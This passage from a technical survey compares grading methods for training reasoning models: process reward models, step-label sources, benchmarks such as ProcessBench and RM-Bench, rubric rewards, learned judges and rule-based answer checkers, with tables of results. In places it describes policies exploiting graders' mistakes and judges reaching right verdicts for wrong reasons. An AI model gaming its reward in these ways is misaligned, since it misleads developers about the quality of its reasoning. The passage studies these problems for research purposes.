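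A larger problem is that continuations measure whether a model can still reach the right answer, which is different from whether the step is correct. Suppose a step contains a sign error, and three of the eight continuations still reach the right answer because they notice the error or make another that cancels it. The soft label is 0.375, but the hard label is "good". The mistake can also go the other way, when a valid step comes early in a problem that the model can rarely finish. The following invented cases show how often the hard rule would call a step good:

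| Step | Chance that one continuation is right | Chance that at least one of eight is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but easy to recover from | 37.5% | 98% |
| Wrong, and hard to recover from | 10% | 57% |
| Valid, on a very hard problem | 5% | 34% |

Sampling more continuations doesn't fix the hard rule, because it gives a wrong step more chances to pass. When Wang, Li and colleagues compared their labels with human labels on 160 steps from GSM8K, accuracy reached 86% with four continuations and fell as they added more. Requiring more successes didn't help either. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that PRMs got worse as the threshold rose from one success in eight towards seven. A plausible reason is that a stricter rule rejects more valid steps on hard problems.

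Labels from a stronger model avoid this confusion because the model judges the step directly. Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team used a 72-billion-parameter model. Outside mathematics, *VersaPRM* (2025) also uses a language model to label steps. Its instructions require a good step to be correct, fit what came before, be a reasonable direction to try and be easy to check. The labeller marks a step bad if verifying it would take extensive effort. A PRM trained on such labels may learn to reject steps that are correct but difficult, which would limit the policy to reasoning that the labelling model can follow.

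### Testing whether a grader finds errors

The usual test of this ability is *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two collections of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A grader has to identify the first wrong step or report that every step is correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so it can't score well by approving everything. One PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels correctly approved 95% of the sound solutions to Omni-MATH problems but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones, which gave it an F1 of 7.7% on those problems.

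Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources of labels using this benchmark and best-of-8 selection. All the PRMs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | *ProcessBench* F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1% | 65.9% |
| Stronger model | 860,000 | 46.5% | 65.3% |
| People (OpenAI's data) | 264,000 | 56.5% | 64.9% |

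The two tests rank the PRMs in opposite orders. The PRM trained on human labels used the fewest solutions and was the best at finding errors, but it was the worst at selection. The differences in selection are small, though, and all three PRMs did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-8 selection, which counts only final answers. A PRM that rejects a solution with a right answer but a wrong step gets no credit for finding the error and may lose a point for passing over a right answer. Such solutions can be common. In *ProcessBench*, the share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step rises from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

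They also found signs that tuning PRMs for best-of-N selection turns them into something close to outcome models. Four of the public PRMs they examined gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. A whole-solution reward model from the same team selected almost as well as their best PRM (68.9% against 69.3%). Best-of-N results can therefore support the claim that a PRM helps pick right answers, but they are poor evidence that it checks reasoning.

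Their own remedy was to keep a training solution only if continuations and the stronger model placed the first error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all the stronger model's labels. They also filtered a larger dataset the same way and used it to train PRMs with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, which scored 73.5% and 78.3% on *ProcessBench*.

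Specialized PRMs have not clearly improved on that level. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) found Qwen's PRM the strongest overall in its comparison, although the paper's own method beat it by 4.2% on the MATH problems. A PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly. General reasoning models may be better at finding errors. OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to act as a judge, scored 87.9% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and much stronger models have appeared since.

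### Turning step scores into one score

Choosing between solutions with a PRM requires a rule for combining the step scores. Suppose solution A has five steps that score 0.95, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95, so the third step looks doubtful. Solution B has twelve steps that each score 0.9.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.90 | B |
| Product | 0.29 | 0.28 | A |
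| Geometric mean | 0.78 | 0.90 | B |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.90 | A |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But the product falls with every extra step, so a short solution with one bad step can score higher than a long one with none. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product for solution A, removes this penalty for length.

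The right rule for combining step scores depends on how the PRM was trained. If it was trained on labels for whether each step is correct, a 0.4 in the middle suggests an error, and a high score later shouldn't cancel it. A PRM trained on labels from continuations instead predicts at each step whether the solution will reach the right answer. A rise from 0.4 to 0.95 then means that the solution recovered, and the last score already takes the earlier steps into account. Zhang and colleagues found in tests that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a stronger model.

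Different rules for combining step scores often give similar answer accuracy. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, the product gave 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) applied the product and the geometric mean to the same scores from a Qwen PRM, choosing among 32 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH-500. The two rules picked different solutions for 216 problems, yet the product picked right answers on 372 problems and the geometric mean on 369. Those 216 choices could matter a great deal to a designer who wants valid reasoning, but answer accuracy doesn't measure which rule picked the better-reasoned solutions.

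### Step scores as rewards

*Math-Shepherd* gives a direct test of step scores in reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral with either a score after every step or an outcome model's score at the end:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Outcome model's score | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PRM's step scores | 84.1% | 33.0% |

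Step scores helped, but the comparison was with a learned outcome model. It doesn't show whether they would have beaten a rule-based checker, which DeepSeek chose for R1.

The same experiment shows why a fixed PRM is a problem. Before training, using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions beat majority voting on MATH-500, 37.3% to 35.1%. After training, majority voting did better, 42.3% to 41.1%. Wang, Li and colleagues think the original PRM was no longer good enough to judge the improved policy.

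PRIME, short for "process reinforcement through implicit rewards", keeps updating the PRM during training and doesn't need step labels. It builds on an idea in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). Developers train a language model $\pi_\phi$ on whether whole solutions have right answers, and define the reward for a solution $y$ as the log of the ratio between its probability under $\pi_\phi$ and under a reference model. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the reward splits into one term per token:

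$$\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token's reward is log 2, or about +0.69. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the reward is −0.69. Adding up the token rewards in a step gives a reward for that step without anyone having labelled the steps.

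*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes how PRIME updates its process reward model (PRM) during training. After each batch of rollouts, PRIME labels the solutions with an answer checker, updates the PRM on those labels, and computes the policy's advantage from both the step rewards and the outcome reward. PRIME's developers compared this with a frozen PRM, which became less accurate on the policy's solutions as training went on, while the updated one improved.

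PRIME's labels come from final answers, so it can help locate what led to success or failure, but it has no independent information about whether the reasoning is valid. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels brought no improvement, perhaps because those labels also come from final answers.

Dense rewards also give a policy more chances to exploit the grader's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* notes that summing the rewards of later steps, as *DeepSeekMath* does, magnifies errors and lets a policy gain reward from steps that score too high.

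### Exact step checks

Some tasks have rules precise enough for a program to check each step. Checking steps this way answers DeepSeek's objections to PRMs, at least for those tasks, because each step is a well-defined move, the program can determine whether it is right, and there is no neural network to exploit.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, did this for three puzzles. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a search program finds the shortest solutions from the current position. A move that begins one of them earns +1, any other legal move 0, and an illegal move −1. For Sudoku the program uses the solution and the current constraints, and for Minesweeper it calculates the probability that each cell holds a mine. The table shows the share of games that a 4-billion-parameter model solved:

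| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Step values estimated from continuations | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Exact step checks | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |

The exact checks gave much better results, but they were not the only difference between the runs. At each position the model proposed four moves and the program played one of the best, which led training through more promising positions. The runs also used different amounts of computation.

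Even an exact checker depends on a choice about what to reward. A valid Sokoban move earns 0 if it leads to a slightly longer solution, and a correct Sudoku entry earns 0 if it isn't in one of the cells the program would fill next. The checker also scores only the move, so the policy could be rewarded for a move it reached by bad reasoning.

Exact checks can extend somewhat beyond puzzles, though most reasoning in ordinary language has no exact rules to check against. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) describes FOVER, which uses formal verification tools to label steps accurately and then trains a PRM on those labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds solutions from program components, each with declared input and output types, and a program checks every component against its declaration.

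### Fourteen subjects

Most of the evidence for PRMs comes from mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested graders on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. They trained graders to judge either the outcome or each step. Some graders gave a score directly, and others wrote out an assessment first. A language model supplied the step labels.

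In mathematics, with OpenAI's human labels, the direct-scoring process reward model beat the direct-scoring outcome model, as earlier work had found. Across the 14 subjects, the two performed about equally. The best grader overall wrote an assessment before judging the outcome, while the one that assessed each step in writing was not competitive.

One of Lee and colleagues' two main explanations is that errors accumulate over long solutions. If a PRM judges each valid step correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it approves every step of a sound ten-step solution 82% of the time, but of a 50-step solution only 36% of the time. They prove that, under their assumptions, a PRM's expected squared error (on a log scale) grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's stays bounded. The bound assumes that the random part of the outcome model's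 error doesn't grow with length, so the contrast is partly a result of that assumption. In the experiments, step graders did lose more accuracy than outcome models as solutions got longer. But when the researchers compared subjects, longer solutions went with smaller gains mainly for the grader that wrote step-by-step assessments (a correlation of −0.61), and hardly at all for the direct-scoring PRM (−0.06).

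The other explanation is bad labels. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the human step labels in the mathematics data, the direct-scoring PRM got much worse. The grader that wrote step assessments was robust to this noise, but it got little training on long solutions, because its training data included only assessments that matched the step labels, and long solutions seldom passed that filter.

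Lee and colleagues also found that PRMs do badly on solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. They call these "aha" solutions because they take the policy to have corrected its mistake, and they count a PRM's rejection of one as an error. Their examples are the 521 solutions of this kind in *ProcessBench*, 15.3% of the total. Zhang and colleagues had used the same 521 solutions to test whether PRMs detect flawed reasoning behind a right answer, and counted finding the wrong step as a success. Some of these solutions may correct their mistakes, while others reach the right answer despite them. Lee and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that step scores don't help much in picking right answers outside mathematics, but they don't test whether step grading leads to more valid reasoning.

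## The case for learned judges

Most of the reasoning that people want from a language model has no answer key. A doctor's explanation of a test result, a legal argument and a research plan can each be good in many different ways, so there is no single correct answer for a program to check them against. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), adds creative writing and long tasks with tools to the list. It also notes that as solutions grow longer and harder, it becomes impractical for people to read them all, and they may need a model's help to find the errors.

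When a task has no final answer to check, a model has to assess the whole response, because only a model can do so millions of times. DeepSeek avoided this problem in R1 by leaving out tasks such as proofs. For those tasks, defenders of learned judges need to show only that a judge's reward is better than none, not that it beats an answer checker. The score is still a proxy for what the designer wants, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so the case depends on what a judge has learned to measure and how well it measures it.

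### Preference models

A preference model learns from labelled pairs of responses to the same problem, but it gives each response its own score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, which comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$, the probability that $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

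Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Training minimizes $\log(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the score of the response labeled as preferred minus the score of the other. This loss is 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1, so training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

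The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for one problem would change neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. A score of 4 on a geometry problem and 1 on an algebra problem therefore doesn't mean that the geometry solution is better. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) also argue in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that these scores are meaningful only within one prompt. No fixed score marks a solution as correct, and the best-scoring solution in a group may still be wrong.

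GRPO can use such scores because it compares rollouts only within a group, and it gets a signal from them even when every rollout is wrong. But it divides by the group's standard deviation, which can turn tiny differences into large advantages. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, got 4.48. A copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" got 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong copy got 4.66. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the long wrong explanation's lead of 0.18 over the correct one would mean only a 54% chance of being preferred. But if the three explanations were a GRPO group, the long wrong one would get an advantage of +1.41 and the correct one −0.65.

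### What preference labels measure

A preference label records which response someone chose, which may not be the valid one. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue that a judge should first check whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both responses pass. If a prompt asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" should rank above "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question.

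People can usually see whether a response follows instructions and whether they like its style. Checking a long derivation or a program takes expertise and time that paid annotators often lack, and Tan and colleagues warn that annotators may then choose the response that is longer or sounds more plausible. A preference model trained on their choices learns what persuades a hurried reader along with what valid reasoning looks like. Some datasets contain no deliberate comparisons. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used pairs of Reddit stories in which the preferred story is the one that got more votes.

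Developers can make the labels more objective by pairing a response that has the right answer with one that has a wrong answer. But this method, like an answer checker, can't distinguish a valid reduction of 16/64 to 1/4 from one that gets the same answer by canceling the sixes, so someone has to read the reasoning to label that pair.

### Judges that write an assessment first

A preference model outputs its score directly. Newer judges, which many papers call generative reward models, write an assessment before giving a verdict. This lets the judge solve the problem itself, check a calculation or count the words in an essay, and developers can read its reasons. When Tan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o only for its preferred response, it chose correctly on 50.9% of their test pairs. A prompt that had it write its own answer first, then analyse both responses, raised this to 56.6%.

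Training a judge helps more than prompting it. Developers often train the judge with GRPO. The judge writes several assessments of the same pair, and each one earns a reward if its verdict matches the label. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge this way to predict a larger model's preferences between stories, and its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 83.2%. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that in 78% of groups, all the sampled verdicts favoured the same response, so a reward for the right choice alone would have provided no training signal from those groups. The developers therefore also rewarded the judge for numerical ratings close to the target ratings.

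Several leading developers now train with judges of this kind. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek replaced ordinary preference models in its V4 with a judge that follows a rubric, and the policy itself acts as the judge. The judge for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric breaks the question "is this a good response?" into smaller questions that a judge can answer more reliably. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each training problem in medicine and science, using OpenAI models that could see a reference answer. In the explicit version of their method, the judge marks each criterion $c_j$ as 0 or 1, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

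$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They set the weights to 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Here is an invented rubric for 16/64, applied to two flawed solutions:

| Criterion | Weight | Cancels the sixes, answers 1/4 | Divides by 16, miscopies the result as 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1/4 as the answer | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
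| Divides both numbers by a common factor | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids cancelling digits | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Writes out the division | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.31** | **0.69** |

The wrong answer earns more than twice as much as the right one. A designer who thinks that's a mistake can raise the weight of the final answer. If the answer is the only criterion, the formula becomes an ordinary answer check, so Gunjal and colleagues describe answer checking as a special case of rubric rewards. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* presents rubrics as a complement to answer checks.

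In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. It did better overall than the explicit version, but it doesn't show how the judge weighed each criterion. A generic rubric used for every problem did worse than rubrics written for each one, because it missed problem-specific requirements.

The team also compared several ways of training on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading rubrics written by physicians. They held out 1,000 conversations for this test:

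| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's 1–10 score | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points over plain scoring, and giving it a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Rubric rewards therefore work best when an expert has already written a good answer. This still takes expert work, but it is a weaker requirement than an answer key because the policy's response can differ from the expert's and still meet the criteria.

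GPT-4o mini was the judge both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so some of the gain may reflect its biases as a judge. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, has an answer key and can be scored without a judge. The rubric-trained policy beat the one trained on plain 1–10 scores on that test by up to 7% in relative terms.

The results of training with a rubric also depend a good deal on the judge that applies it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. The trained policies scored between 29.6% and 33.9% on HealthBench, against 25.7% for the untrained model. The choice of judge could therefore affect the score about as much as whether the policy was trained at all. With several of the judges, the policy also learned to write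 much longer answers.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that explains its verdicts can still reach the right one through bad reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how often this happens. The researchers started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators compare two responses and explain their choices. They took 250 examples from each of four areas (code, general conversation, science and other languages) and used GPT-5 to extract the annotators' specific criticisms, discarding vague praise and repetition. This left three to seven criticisms per example.

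They then had 19 models choose the better response and list five reasons. A further model matched these reasons with the annotators' criticisms, giving each match a score from 0 to 1. Each reason could match only one criticism, so a single broad complaint couldn't earn credit several times. If the best matching for example $k$ totals $S_k$ and the annotators made $n_k$ criticisms, the *rationale consistency* over $N$ examples is

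$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both models correctly chose response B. The annotators had criticized response A for omitting the name, using hashtags and exceeding the limit, and response B for leaving out the idea of playing in advance. o3 found three of these four points. o3-mini found none, and instead praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the heading was accurate.

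Even the best models scored only around 0.4. The measure gives no credit for a real flaw that the annotators missed, and two careful people could list different flaws, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of the models' reasons were wrong. The measure is more useful for comparing judges. The scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching, and the ranking of judges was similar on creative-writing examples with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

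Wang, Liu and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to protect different goals of its own. Nothing in this study implies that the judges have such an intention.

The researchers then trained judges with one of two rewards. The first was 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second multiplied this by a score for the judge's reasons, so a judge earned nothing unless its verdict was right and at least one reason matched one of the annotators' criticisms. The score for reasons was *average precision*, which is higher when the important reasons come early. If the annotators made four criticisms and a judge matches two of them with its first and third reasons, its score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the matching reasons come fourth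 and fifth, its score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

| | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that only praise one response | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judges' reasons worse. The judges shifted from citing specific evidence to praising the winner in general terms, as if they had picked a side first and justified it afterwards. Rewarding both verdicts and reasons reversed the decline, but most of the improvement was on data similar to the training data. On creative writing, the judge ended up only slightly better than it started. Rewarding reasons alone also failed, because the judges then gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasons.

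A judge trained only on verdicts is itself a policy trained by an answer checker, so this result bears on the success-rate argument for answer checking. That argument depends on good reasoning earning rewards more often than bad reasoning. A verdict between two responses is easy to guess, and surface features such as length often point to the one that people preferred. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that careful checking was only weakly related to the reward, so training does little to preserve it.

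Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern with a different method. Their judge writes a rubric, says which response wins on each criterion and then gives an overall verdict. Training on the overall verdict raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the consistency of the judge's process with human evaluations fell from 30.2% to 27.4%. They then added guidance from reference rubrics and a reward for agreeing with a second model that saw one criterion at a time and never saw the overall verdict. Verdict accuracy rose to 76.7% and process consistency to 35.3%. The study also used HelpSteer3 and a Qwen evaluator, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

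### How accurate judges are

Three benchmarks test whether judges can recognize correct reasoning. *JudgeBench* contains 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses to hard problems with known answers, with one right and one wrong response in each pair. Because the same model wrote both, differences in style reveal little about which is correct. A judge that compares the two responses sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error, so random guessing would score 25%. A preference model that gave random scores would get 50%, because its scores don't depend on the order.

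*RM-Bench* tests whether reward models favor correct responses regardless of style. Each right and wrong response comes in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. In the hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In 2024, the top-ranked reward model on the benchmark, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the correct solution higher in only 28.4% of the hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% in programming.

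Judges that reason first have done much better since:

| Judge | *JudgeBench* | *RM-Bench*, mathematics | *RM-Bench*, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a preference model | 62.3% | 60.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56.6% | 67.5% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on verdicts | 75.7% | 95.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 82.0% | 95.5% | 84.4% |

The *RM-Bench* figures here average the easy, normal and hard comparisons. In mathematics, the best-trained Qwen judge averaged 95.5%, so even if it made no mistakes on the easy and normal comparisons, it got at least 86.5% of the hard ones right and preferred the polished wrong solution at most 13.5% of the time. For code, the same calculation gives a limit of 46.8%. Some of the gain may come from the test format, since *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* cautions that judges that see both responses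 together aren't directly comparable with models that score each one separately. The mathematics problems come from MATH, a public dataset that newer models may have seen in training.

*RewardBench 2* reduces that risk by taking most of its prompts from unpublished conversations with chatbots. A judge has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. In the mid-2025 results, the preference model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average over six areas, at 84.1%. In mathematics, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 89.8%, against 77.6% for the preference model.

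Defenders of learned judges can fairly reply that early preference models are a poor guide to what a judge can do. Extra reasoning helps the same model judge better. On *JudgeBench*, o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. All of these judges predate the much stronger models available in late 2026.

o3-mini did so well here despite giving such poor reasons in the Qwen study, possibly because *JudgeBench* problems have definite answers, so a judge can solve the problem and see which response agrees. Tan and colleagues found that a model's overall accuracy as a judge was usually close to its accuracy at solving the same problems. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. Judging was easier than solving in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%) and harder in programming (59.5% against 73.8%). A judge that works this way acts as an answer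 checker that produces its own answer key. Its score is good evidence that it can recognize right answers, but weaker evidence that it can assess an argument when there is no single answer to compare.

### From accurate judges to better policies

A judge that does well on a fixed test may still give poor rewards in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench produced worse policies. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model also depends on the policy. A reward model from a different model family than the policy could give much worse results, even if it ranked higher on the benchmark.

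Some direct training results favour judges. Wang, Liu and colleagues used their two kinds of Qwen judge to train a policy, then tested it on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests. On creative writing, the policy scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the judge trained on verdicts, and 69.1% after training with the judge trained on reasons as well. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested their own company's calibrated judge and report that a small model trained with it reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as one trained with the answer key, although the judge did not see the reference answers.

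Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reason first do not always train better policies. They compared judges that reason before choosing between two stories with judges that give only the choice. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on stories written by people. But policies trained with the answer-only judges wrote better stories in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the same reference judge. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy's rating peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. The rating with the reasoning judge then fell to 501 by the end of the run, below the 542 that a policy reached with an untrained reasoning judge.

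This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and the answer-only judges were trained to imitate labels. The reference judge was also an answer-only model trained to imitate labels, so it could favour policies trained with similar judges. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, GRPO rewarded the reasoning judges only for their verdicts, and the same kind of training made the Qwen judges' reasons worse. If these judges' reasons also got worse, the judges may have relied on cues that worked on the human-written test stories but failed on the new stories the policy learned to write.

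## When graders disagree about whether an answer is right

The simplest dispute between graders is about whether a final answer matches the reference answer, regardless of the reasoning. A person with enough time can usually settle this, so researchers can measure how often each grader is wrong. They mostly report *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, and *recall*, the share of right answers that the grader accepts. A recall of 0.90 means that the grader rejects 10% of right answers. Converting precision into a false-accept rate is harder, because precision also depends on how many of the graded answers were right.

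### Right answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate R1. The problems came from four mathematics collections that developers use for training, and from a fifth collection that covers general science. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference, and two people who checked 1,000 of its labels agreed with it closely. The table shows recall:

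| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify, from Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.98 in every case, so an answer that passed the rules was almost certainly right. VERL, which mostly compares strings, rejected on average about one in seven correct mathematics answers. The other two can interpret formulas but still miss many equivalent forms. In one example, the reference answer was $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four things from $n$, and the rules rejected the equivalent $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$.

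Some rejections have little to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, for example by adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore a mistake, and nobody has to label the answers. Xin scored each program only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle. The last column of the table uses Xin's counts to recalculate the scores with every rewrite included for every program.

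| Checker | Accepts, of rewrites it claims to handle | Accepts, of all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison, from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | 87% |
| SymPy, with text and numeric comparison first | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX formulas | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

DeepSeekMath's program lost its lead because it rejected every unreduced fraction, a form it was never claimed to handle. The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused most of their failures, including 93% of those in the LaTeX setting. The SymPy checker gave no verdict on about an eighth of the rewrites and was right about all the others.

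These rates don't predict how many rewards a training run would lose, because models produce some of these rewrites more often than others. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Math-Verify accepted 95% of the right answers to MATH problems, well above either of its scores here.

Xin also found that the SymPy checker accepts some wrong answers because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. AIME answers go no higher than 999, so a developer who tested the checker only on AIME problems would not see this fault.

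### What a model can recover

A language model can recognize many of the equivalent answers that rules miss. Huang and colleagues gave several models only the mathematics answers that Math-Verify hadn't accepted. Random guessing had a precision of 17% on this set, which suggests that roughly one in six of the rejected answers was right. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right.

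When a model accepts one of these answers, it is disagreeing with the rules. Its precision on this set is therefore the share of such disputes in which the model is right:

| Model | Precision on rejected answers | Right answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 17% | 44% |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% | 49% |
| The same model after fine-tuning by Huang and colleagues | 73% | 62% |
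| R1-Distill, 7 billion parameters | 79% | 59% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned for checking | 90% | 78% |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned for checking | 90% | 86% |

When the small R1-Distill model was the sole checker, it accepted just 72% to 78% of right answers, partly because it reasoned excessively about easy comparisons. Huang and colleagues therefore applied the rules first and used the model only to recheck answers the rules had rejected. On DeepScaleR, this raised recall from 0.935 to 0.968, while precision fell from 0.995 to 0.986. On Skywork-OR1, where the answers are harder to compare, recall rose from 0.877 to 0.903 and precision fell from 0.988 to 0.954.

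They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepScaleR. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with the rules alone, and to 57.3% when the small R1-Distill model reviewed the answers the rules had rejected. The review made training take 25.7% longer. Most of the improvement came from the rules, even though they rejected some correct answers throughout training. But training for longer with the rules alone didn't close the gap.

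### A better test score and a worse reward

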